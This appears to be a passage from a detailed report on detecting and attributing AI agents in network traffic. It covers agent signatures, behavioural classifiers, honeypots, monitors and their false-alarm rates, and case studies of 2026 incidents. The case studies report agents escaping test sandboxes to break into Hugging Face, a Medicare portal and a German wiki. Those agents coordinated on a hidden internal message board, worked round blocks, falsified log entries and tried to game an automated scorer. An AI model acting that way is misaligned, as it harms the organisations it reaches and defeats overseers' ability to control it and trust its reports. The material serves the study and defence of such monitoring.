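| User | The engineer | Normally nothing; the shop has its own records | Web Bot Auth does not cover human users |
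| Session | The checkout repair | A session number, if the agent sends one | Web Bot Auth does not require one |

The operator is easy to misidentify. If the shop used a hosted agent, the signature would identify the agent's provider rather than the shop, and the provider may sign for all its customers with the same key. A request can also carry several signatures. If the shop's agent worked through another company's remote browser, both could sign, and the receiving site would learn that the browser had forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not whether the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

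### Recognising agents that don't sign

Three research groups have tested how well a website can recognise agents without their cooperation. Each trained a classifier on visits to its own test site to tell agents from people and identify which agent was visiting.

| Study | Sample | Weaker signals | Strongest signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | 1,370 visits by six agents, three browser-automation tools and people | Address: 59.6% correct; opening TLS message: 45.4% | All signals, including browser details: 99.3% |
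| Kang and colleagues | 180 agent visits, 30 people, 90 crawler visits | TLS: 76.7%; HTTP headers: 82.0% | Mouse and keyboard behaviour: 100%, crawlers excluded |
| Wang and colleagues | About 7,000 visits by seven agents, 546 by people | Browser details: F1 of 0.82 | Typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour: F1 above 0.999 |

Behaviour is a good way to tell agents from people because most agents don't yet try to move like people. In Wang and colleagues' tests, agents' pointers jumped straight to what they were about to click, while people's pointers left a continuous trail. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields directly, and those that typed left only a few milliseconds between keys. Fayolle and colleagues found that "stealth" settings, meant to disguise an agent, could make it easier to spot because they produced combinations of browser details that real visitors rarely have.

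These scores probably overstate how well the methods would work on an ordinary website. Each classifier chose from a fixed list of agents it had seen in training. When Wang and colleagues tested theirs on a task it had not seen, the F1 score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, although adding browser details kept it above 0.93. To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues had all 30 people use the researchers' laptop, so some of the signals that seemed to identify humans may have identified the laptop. With a sample of only 30 people, the true error rate for people could be nearly 10% even if none of them were misclassified.

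Even a small error rate matters when most visitors are human. Suppose a site gets 10,000 visits a day, 100 of them from agents, and its classifier catches nearly all the agents but wrongly flags 0.7% of the people. It would flag about 69 people a day, so roughly four in ten of its flags would be wrong.

None of this would help much with the shop's upload, because a script doesn't use a mouse or keyboard. A site can often tell that traffic comes from a script, but that doesn't show whether an agent started the script. Fayolle and colleagues found that when the agent OpenClaw fetched pages with a Python library, its opening TLS message had a fingerprint they also recorded for cURL, a common download tool that people run by hand.

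Identifying the model behind an agent is harder still. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls and timing of 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon, and trained classifiers to tell the models apart. When every model ran in the same scaffolding, the F1 score reached 0.96 for the most recognisable model. A classifier trained with one kind of scaffolding did little better than chance on another, though training on both raised the average F1 score to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier also did not reliably detect when a visitor was a model absent from its training data. An investigator could use the classifier's result as a lead but should be very cautious about treating it as proof.

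### Decoy servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, imitates a real system but has no legitimate users, so anyone who logs in is suspect, which avoids most false alarms about ordinary visitors. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy for catching AI agents that break into servers. Its files contain planted instructions addressed to a language model. If a visitor follows them, the decoy prompts the visitor for its original instructions, which could reveal what the attacker wanted. The decoy also measures how fast the visitor replies. The researchers assume that ordinary attack software can't answer human-like questions and that people can't answer as quickly as a model, so a visitor that answers them that quickly is probably an agent.

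The method misses agents that ignore planted instructions, and *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to ignore them. Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. In one experiment the paper cites, an attacking agent correctly identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its prompt listed specific clues, and in 19% when it didn't.

Catching an agent doesn't reveal who runs it, although its original instructions may contain hints. A system called BlackSea leaves booby-trapped files that run code on the attacker's machine if the agent takes them. That could identify the operator, but running code on someone else's computer without permission may be illegal. The code could also run on an innocent business's computers if the attacker had hijacked that business's agent.

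### Unsigned requests and tracking

Signatures identify only agents that sign, and an attacker has little reason to. Meunier and Major intend their protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, and they warn that a missing signature is not evidence of anything. Honest agents may also gain little from signing. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, only one of seven agents, Manus, failed to complete its tasks, probably because it had identified itself. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, a Cloudflare check stopped ChatGPT Agent, the only agent that signed, while OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got through. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT Agent's headers slowed the check but did not establish that the signature was the cause.

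Sites could require identification. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that this would be fairly easy for services that deal only with agents and harder for those with human visitors. (A later section covers the identity requirements in the Stop Rogue AI Act, a US bill.) Wang and colleagues propose using behaviour to recognise agents that don't sign their requests. The shop could also add signatures at its egress gateway, which would cover the script as well as the agent. But adding headers there would require TLS inspection, with the drawbacks described earlier.

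Identifiers also create privacy and security risks. If an agent sent the same personal identifier everywhere, websites could compare records and track its user across the web. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows which model an agent uses can choose tricks that work on that model. Meunier and Major therefore advise against keys tied to a person and recommend replacing keys regularly. But the key file's address stays the same when the keys change, so a sole trader who published keys on her own website would still be easy to track.

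A possible compromise is to reveal the user only after an incident. The agent would send each site a random number, new for every session, and its provider would keep a private record of the user behind each number. Sites could not use the numbers to track anyone, but a site that suffered an incident could ask the provider to identify the user. Much of the groundwork exists. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one organisation's systems, from global ones that anyone on the internet can use, and describes how to map between them. Meunier and Major's draft lets an agent sign extra headers, so the signed request could include the random number.

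This would work only if the provider kept accurate records and answered honestly. In the Hugging Face attack, the provider would have been OpenAI, whose own agents carried out the attack. Someone would also have to decide what counts as an incident, since a site could otherwise learn a user's identity by complaining about a harmless request.

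## Finding an incident in the traffic

Nobody will ask whose agent sent the customer list unless someone notices that it was sent. The shop's firewall recorded the upload, but as one line among thousands. Nobody at a small shop reads the whole log, so software has to pick out the lines that deserve attention, and a person then has to decide what they mean.

### From record to decision

For the forty-megabyte upload, the process would go roughly like this:

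1. The firewall records the connection.
2. A detector, which is a program that checks records as they arrive, finds something unusual about this one and raises an alert.
3. Someone at the shop, or another program, does a quick check known as triage. This removes obvious false alarms and gives the other alerts a severity, so that a possible leak of customer data comes before a failed download.
4. An investigator matches the firewall's record to the agent's log and looks for the cause.
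5. A person decides whether to stop the agent, replace the shop's access keys, tell customers or close the alert.

AI providers usually run several detectors at different speeds. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs as it works, slower classifiers that examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. Only a fast filter could stop the upload. A slower review might explain it better, but the customer list would already have been sent. Some agent incidents in 2026 went unnoticed for months.

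### Fixed rules

A fixed rule defines in advance which traffic is acceptable. The shop could list the sites its agent needs (the model's developer, the package registry, the delivery company and the code host) and raise an alert for traffic to any other site. The upload to the file-sharing site would break this rule regardless of what the file contained or who was to blame.

Such a list is particularly useful against hijacking, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that reads planted instructions to download and run a program from an attacker's site. A firewall that blocked unlisted sites would stop the download even if the model followed the instructions.

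Other rules detect signatures, which are patterns from known attacks, or numbers that cross a threshold. US federal agencies use signatures on their own networks. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an alert from a Microsoft monitor that fires when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. Lowering the threshold or shortening the period would catch more faults but also cause more false alarms.

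The main weakness of a destination list is that an agent can misuse a permitted site. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. That site would be on the list if the shop also hosted its code there. Claude Code now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, which a firewall usually can't tell from an address.

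Lists also tend to grow. Each new site the agent legitimately needs causes an alert until someone adds it, and a busy engineer may prefer to write one broad exception. Anthropic found similarly broad rules for commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered general-purpose programs such as Python, which can do almost anything.

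### Baselines of normal behaviour

A statistical baseline doesn't require listing everything in advance. The monitor records what an agent normally does, such as which sites it contacts and how much it sends, and flags departures. If the shop's agent had never sent more than a megabyte at once, forty megabytes to a new site would stand out. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ suggests asking whether an agent is using unusual resources or attempting operations that make no sense for its role.

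Comparing traffic with a baseline of normal behaviour can catch attacks that nobody has written a rule for, but it misses harm that looks normal, such as an agent sending a customer list to the delivery company in the same small requests it uses for prices. The baseline can also include bad behaviour that was already going on when the monitor started recording, so the monitor treats it as normal.

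A bigger difficulty is that an agent's normal behaviour changes with its task. An agent that repairs a checkout page on Monday and tidies a database on Tuesday will contact different systems each day. Steven Schiffer of Akamai, which sells network security, reports in *Mapping Today’s Nonhuman Interactions Requires a Better Radar* that six agents on a single home computer needed constant tuning because they kept trying to reach resources outside their assigned material.

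The operator also has to decide how unusual a run must be before it causes an alert. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) sets this threshold using only runs that the operator trusts, so no examples of failure are needed. The detector scores those runs, and the operator picks a threshold that, for example, only 10% of them exceed. With that setting, the detector caught 63.2% of failed runs in the paper's tests.

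### A matrix of who contacts whom

Tsoukatos and colleagues propose a traffic matrix as a compact record of agents' normal communications. Each row is a sender, each column is a receiver, and each entry is the number of messages from that sender to that receiver.

Suppose the shop now runs a coordinating agent that gives jobs to three helper agents. The helpers are supposed to report only to the coordinator. An hour of their traffic might look like this:

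| Sender | To coordinator | To helper A | To helper B | To helper C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Helper A | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helper B | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Helper C | 10 + 1*i* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 4 is suspicious because only the first row and first column should contain anything. Helper B sent four messages to helper C, and the shop should find out why. The entry 10 + 1*i* means that ten of helper C's messages to the coordinator arrived and one failed. This is a complex number, where *i* is the square root of minus one, used here only to keep two counts in one cell. The whole table adds up to 67 + 1*i*, or 67 delivered messages and one failure. Failures are worth counting because agents often abandon tasks or time out, and repeated failures could also come from an agent trying an address that the firewall blocks.

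The shop could add a column for every outside address its agents contact. A matrix with a column for every address on the internet would be enormous and almost entirely zeros, so the researchers use software that stores only the nonzero entries.

A simulation tested the idea. A coordinator in the corner of a grid sent helpers out to map it, and each helper could see only the squares immediately around it. The four versions of the simulation differed only in how the agents communicated. One matrix recorded the original senders and final receivers, and another recorded every intermediate hop.

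When every helper could reach the coordinator directly, both matrices had the same simple shape as the shop's table without the suspicious 4. When messages could travel only 20 squares and helpers relayed them for each other, the first matrix kept that shape but the second filled with traffic between helpers. In the third version, two senior helpers directed the others, and the matrix showed this chain of command. Reducing the range to five squares made many messages fail.

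The researchers argue that a departure from these patterns would be easy to see, but they report no test with a misbehaving agent, so they give no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The helpers followed simple programmed rules and did not use a language model to make decisions. The researchers leave monitoring real agents to future work.

The simulation also shows why real agents would be harder to monitor. Messages between helpers are suspicious in the first version and routine in the third, so interpreting them requires knowing how the agents are currently organised. That can change during a task, because many real agents start and stop helpers as they work. The matrix also leaves out the size and content of messages. If each transfer counts as one message, the forty-megabyte upload adds 1 to a cell, the same as a request for a delivery price.

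### Language models that review sessions

A language model can read the record of a session and judge whether the agent did what the user asked. The record must include content, from either the agent's log or decrypted traffic, so that the model can compare, for example, an engineer's request for a bug fix with the agent's upload of a customer list.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the web pages and files the agent read, which might contain planted instructions. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons at length about whatever the first flagged.

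| Anthropic's test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, from 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history. The sample of 52 is small, but it consists of real mistakes, which are probably harder to judge than obvious thefts.

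Models that review logs also flag problems that aren't there. Tang and colleagues used a model to find developers' objections. It produced 29,896 episodes, but only 53.9% of them passed a second round of checks. Sometimes the model had flagged behaviour as wrong although the developer hadn't complained. At other times it attributed a fault to the agent because the log lacked a file or tool result that would have explained what happened.

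Cost is another limit. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an Anthropic finding that classifiers checking a model's output in real time can add over 20% to the cost of running it. A reviewer also can't find incidents in sessions it never receives. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found such gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring, which did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code and missed all calls by subagents (agents that another agent starts).

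### Why most alerts are false

False alarms are a bigger problem for detecting incidents than for recognising agents on a website, because incidents are usually much rarer than visits by agents. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate therefore limits how useful an intrusion detector can be.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a large provider handles 10 million agent sessions a day, and 10 of them are incidents. Its detector catches 90% of incidents and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it flags one harmless session in a thousand. A second check examines every alert and keeps 95% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones.

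| | Incidents | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in a day | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Alerts from the detector | 9 | about 10,000 |
| Alerts left after the second check | about 8.6 | about 100 |

Without the second check, fewer than one alert in a thousand is real. If each alert takes five minutes to examine, the provider needs more than 100 people working eight-hour days. With the second check, about one alert in 13 is real, and examining the alerts takes about nine hours of work a day.

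The improvement depends on the two checks making their mistakes independently. The provider may have measured the second check's 1% on ordinary sessions, but that check receives only sessions the detector has flagged. These include backups and security tests that resemble theft, and the second check may flag them too. If it kept 20% of the detector's false alerts, the provider would have about 2,000 a day.

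Anthropic's two stages are probably not independent, since both read the same input and only the final instruction differs. But Anthropic measured them together, so it didn't have to assume independence to get its figures. Those figures imply that the second stage kept about 5% of the false alerts and 89% of the true ones. A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence, such as when the firewall flags an upload and a model then reads the engineer's request.

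Whether false alarms are independent also matters within a session. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector that examines each call an agent makes for signs of a leak. Its false-alarm rate was 5% per call. If the errors had been independent, about 69% of sessions would have had at least one flag. The real figure was 59%, because the flags tended to cluster in the same sessions. An operator who wants to know how many sessions alerts would interrupt therefore has to measure that number directly.

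The rarer incidents are, the larger the share of alerts that are false. In recent tests reported in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, at least 97% of the detector's alerts were correct, but 87% of the test runs were failures. The paper calculates that only 25% of alerts would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. It recommends setting the alert threshold according to how many alerts the staff can handle.

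*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar problem with attacks. One detector would score a random attack above a random harmless run about 88% of the time, but if 2% of runs were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With ordinary harmless runs, 11.7% of alerts were correct, compared with 3.9% when all the harmless runs were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks.

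### Measurements from working systems

Few companies have published what happens when they monitor real agents. The most useful figures come from Snowflake, a data company that is adding an agent monitor to its products. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* describes a review of 610 internal sessions that its detector had flagged:

| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 |
| Possible | 2 |
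| Needed more context | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

Of the flagged sessions, 92% were legitimate and 3.4% were confirmed detections. Much of the legitimate work was security review, troubleshooting or checking permissions, which can involve the same steps as an attack. Snowflake warns that these figures don't measure accuracy in normal use. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how many incidents the detector missed.

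Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* reports that the company now checks about 18,000 internal agent sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2%, or at most 36. In a separate trial on about 12,000 sessions from engineers, the system flagged three people. One case was a real incident in which an agent had shut down a process for everyone using a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software work that resembled network scanning. Three other models reviewed every session, including those the detector had not flagged, but Snowflake gives no figure for missed incidents.

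Another company, Codenotary, has a much higher flag rate, but the two rates aren't comparable because Codenotary counts interactions rather than whole sessions and includes problems such as excessive use of the model. According to Techzine's *New AI runtime risks demand large-scale AI runtime telemetry*, it monitors over three million agent interactions a day for its customers and flags about 7%, or roughly 210,000. Codenotary sells the monitoring product, and the article gives no independent check of how many of the alerts were real.

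### What people catch

Human review is often the last step, but people don't reliably catch dangerous requests when they see too many requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced a routine permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests.

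Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects. They were also trying to finish a coding task, whereas a security analyst is paid to examine alerts. But analysts get tired too, and Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres, the teams that handle such alerts, experience burnout.

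People are more useful when they notice something the monitors missed. Chen and colleagues studied how Microsoft discovered faults in its generative AI cloud services, including those that provide OpenAI's models. They identified hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 by the name of the service or by words such as "GPT" in the incident's title, and compared them with an equal number from other services. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. Automated monitors reported the rest.

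The researchers attribute the gap partly to the immaturity of the AI services. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from those of other services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents reported by the AI services' monitors, compared with 3.8% for other services. Even 11.0% is low compared with the false-alarm rates of detectors of agent misconduct, probably because a failed call is much easier to recognise than an unauthorised one.

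Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% as evidence of gaps in automated monitoring, but it provides little direct evidence about agents. The incidents were mostly slow services, failed deployments and bad output at one company, before agents were common. The figure also covers only incidents that somebody found, so it isn't the share of all incidents that monitors would miss.

It does support the more limited point that a monitoring system needs a way for outsiders to report problems. Users were often the ones who reported bad output from the AI services, because the services appeared to be working normally and returned no error. Similarly, if the firewall had no rule against the shop's upload, the shop might first hear of the leak from a customer who found her address on the file-sharing site.

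## How the agent incidents of 2026 were discovered

Outsiders also noticed some real incidents first. In each case below, the sender (the organisation running the agent), the receiver (the owner of the system it reached) or a third party could have noticed first.

| Incident | Activity | First noticed | Who noticed, and how | When the sender told the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face, from its security records | 20 July |
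| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 or 12 August | OpenAI, from a review of old runs | 10 September |
| German programming wiki | From May | June | The wiki's moderators, who began deleting pages | Unclear; OpenAI acknowledged it publicly on 5 September |
| Three organisations reached in Anthropic's tests | From April | July | Anthropic, from stored records | Unclear; Anthropic disclosed it publicly on 30 July |
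| Mining by Alibaba's ROME model | 2025 or earlier | During training | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | The servers were Alibaba's own |

The two receivers that noticed something did so fairly quickly but could not easily tell whose agents were involved. OpenAI and Anthropic had records that could have shown this, but didn't examine them closely until weeks or months later. ROME, described earlier, is the only case in the table where a traffic alert led the sender directly to the agent.

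### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The test was supposed to run in a closed environment, but agents reached the internet and then the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. According to Dubach, the agents entered those systems on 11 July and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

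Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a system that uses a language model to sort through security records. Several signals taken together revealed the attack, which had spread over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that its weekend response had been slower than it wanted.

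The company could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model it used or who ran it. It reported the attack to the police. The next day OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains how the two companies made the connection. On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual calls to an identity system, which controls what each account may do. Staff traced the calls to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. The staff contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face said its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

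The companies needed records from both ends to confirm what had happened. Hugging Face's evidence pointed to OpenAI, although OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the server's name. The companies might have identified the agents sooner if they had exchanged evidence earlier. OpenAI's public admission came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

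The alert on 19 July came from agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI treats this second break-in as a separate chain of events. Without it, the connection might have taken longer to find.

Hugging Face also had to work out what the agents had done, so it gave language models a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, so it used an open model on its own computers. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. skybrian's summary in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that it reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. Most receivers would not have such logs, only their own side of the traffic.

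### The alerts OpenAI had already received

OpenAI's monitors had detected related activity well before the attack. The agents were using an internal server, meant to supply them with software packages, as a message board.

| Alert | What caused it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which respond | Traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
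| 5 July | The package server had failed after heavy use by agents | Found that agents had gained administrator access; took the server offline and rebuilt it; resumed security tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual calls to the identity system | Stopped the tests; connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The first alert is the best evidence in this case for monitoring network traffic. A port sweep is visible without reading any content, and the tool detected it two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Responders even found the message board, but they then misjudged whether the activity was dangerous. Nobody stopped it, possibly because scanning looks fairly normal in a test of hacking ability, though OpenAI doesn't give the reason.

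OpenAI responded much more strongly on 5 July, but it says the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't understand the significance of the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI had an even earlier record from 26 May, when a service that gave some agents controlled access to the web logged one of them writing a file to Hugging Face's public platform. OpenAI now lists this as the earliest confirmed file that its agents wrote to an outside platform. The agent wrote it 46 days before the July break-in, in a different research project, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the two. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also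 saw cases of forbidden internet access. Anyone checking the existing records would therefore have seen that agents were reaching outside systems, even if they couldn't have predicted the attack.

OpenAI has since installed a monitor that reads a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text the model writes while working through a problem. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed and tested the monitor after learning what the attack looked like. The claim also doesn't cover how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged.

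An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June someone looked at the test and let it continue. The change in procedure may therefore matter more than the new monitor. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August.

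Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* mainly on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, which included the models' reasoning. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board. These agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

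Wijk and colleagues disagree with Hugging Face about why the agents attacked. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's view that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions. After reading the agents' messages and reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had received unintentionally impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Hugging Face's conclusion was reasonable given the stolen data it saw, but network records could hardly have shown the agents' motive.

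Agents had successfully falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, though always on a small scale. An agent could make it appear that it had run a different command than it had. This is a good reason to keep a separate traffic record on a system the agent can't alter. Investigators also can't assume the agent's log is correct when it conflicts with the firewall's.

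The investigation has several limits, most of which the researchers describe themselves:

- OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.
- How OpenAI detected and handled the incident was out of scope, so the dates of its internal alerts rest on its own account.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.
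- The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they call those agents often unreliable.
- They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

The researchers also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Others have had less access. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked OpenAI for its logs on 10 August and complained on 2 September that it had not released them.

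### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs a website with statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. On 18 June an OpenAI agent that had been told to research medical spending got into the website and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

The Australian government says it heard about this 84 days later. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, and 30 passed after. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August as the date of discovery. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, says OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. (The access took place early on 19 June in Australia, so the delay is 83 days if both dates are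 Australian.)

OpenAI found the incident in a review that followed the Hugging Face attack and covered what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs. The necessary records had therefore existed since June, and a monitor checking them as they arrived might have caught the access the same day. Searching that many runs is difficult, though, because even a detector that wrongly flagged one run in a million would produce a thousand false alerts per billion runs.

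The second part of the delay is harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew which agency its agent had entered. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The notice, when it came, was an email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Information Age sets out what happened next, in Australian time:

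1. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, and nobody noticed it that day.
2. Staff found it at 2:12 p.m. on 11 September, during a daily check of the inbox.
3. They began testing the reported weakness on Monday 14 September, after the weekend.
4. They confirmed it on 15 September. According to TechRadar, they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day.
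5. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, says that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for more details on 22 September, a week after confirming the weakness. The government announced the breach on 24 September. Both the government and OpenAI were slow, but OpenAI's delay was far longer.

The receiver might also have caught the agent in June. In *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says that the portal repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way around the blocks, and that the inquiry will examine why government systems failed to detect the breach. A monitor can look for patterns such as a string of refusals followed by a successful request. According to OpenAI's email, the agent also created a small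 test file on the server. It is for the inquiry to determine whether the portal logged the refusals and whether anyone could have distinguished them from routine probing.

Accounts differ on how far the activity spread. Bot Mutiny says the agent reached four government systems. TechRadar names three other agencies that may have been affected, but says this is unconfirmed. Information Age says the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of these three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

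### The German wiki

In May, OpenAI agents working on web-search tasks began posting messages on DSEwiki, an old German wiki about software development. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the agents' environment was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. The wiki's moderators started deleting the agents' pages in June, but the agents kept posting.

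The public learned of this from outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, who reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published a report on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

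The date when OpenAI found out is less certain. The researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI addresses viewed the wiki. According to Fortune (2026), they interpreted this to mean that OpenAI employees had probably learned of the posts and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI knew well before it said anything in public, but other explanations are possible. Sources also disagree on the number of edits, with Reuters reporting more than 15,000 and the researchers about 17,000.

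Either number would have been easy to detect. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, so even a crude baseline would have flagged the change within hours. OpenAI could have used a fixed rule that raised an alert whenever an agent in a read-only environment sent a write request, provided the traffic passed through a checkpoint that could tell reading from writing. The service that logged the write to Hugging Face in May could evidently make that distinction, but it is not clear whether the wiki traffic went through the same service.

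### Incidents in other companies' tests

Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. If Flores is right about the unread logs described earlier, Anthropic could have found the break-ins up to three months sooner. The three organisations could also have found them, but Flores discusses only Anthropic's records.

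Jose and Thomas list Google and Meta among the companies that have disclosed similar incidents. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, says that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. The article calls this the first known case of a model leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, although Anthropic's break-ins apparently began a month earlier. It doesn't say who discovered the activity or when the companies were told, so the case provides no evidence for or against monitoring.

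OpenAI has described incidents that occurred while outside evaluators were testing its models, and it attributes at least one to a misconfigured environment that allowed access to the public internet. In such a test, the evaluator is the operator and controls the firewall. The developer may receive the model calls but won't necessarily see the connections that the evaluator's computers make.

### How much the cases can prove

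The table includes only incidents that someone noticed and someone published. An agent that broke into a small company's server, took a file and left no obvious trace would not be in it. The cases therefore can't establish what share of incidents monitoring catches, or whether senders usually notice before receivers. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so even the known cases are not all described here.

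The discoveries weren't independent of each other. OpenAI found the Medicare access because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review old runs. If Hugging Face had missed the break-in, both incidents might have stayed hidden for longer.

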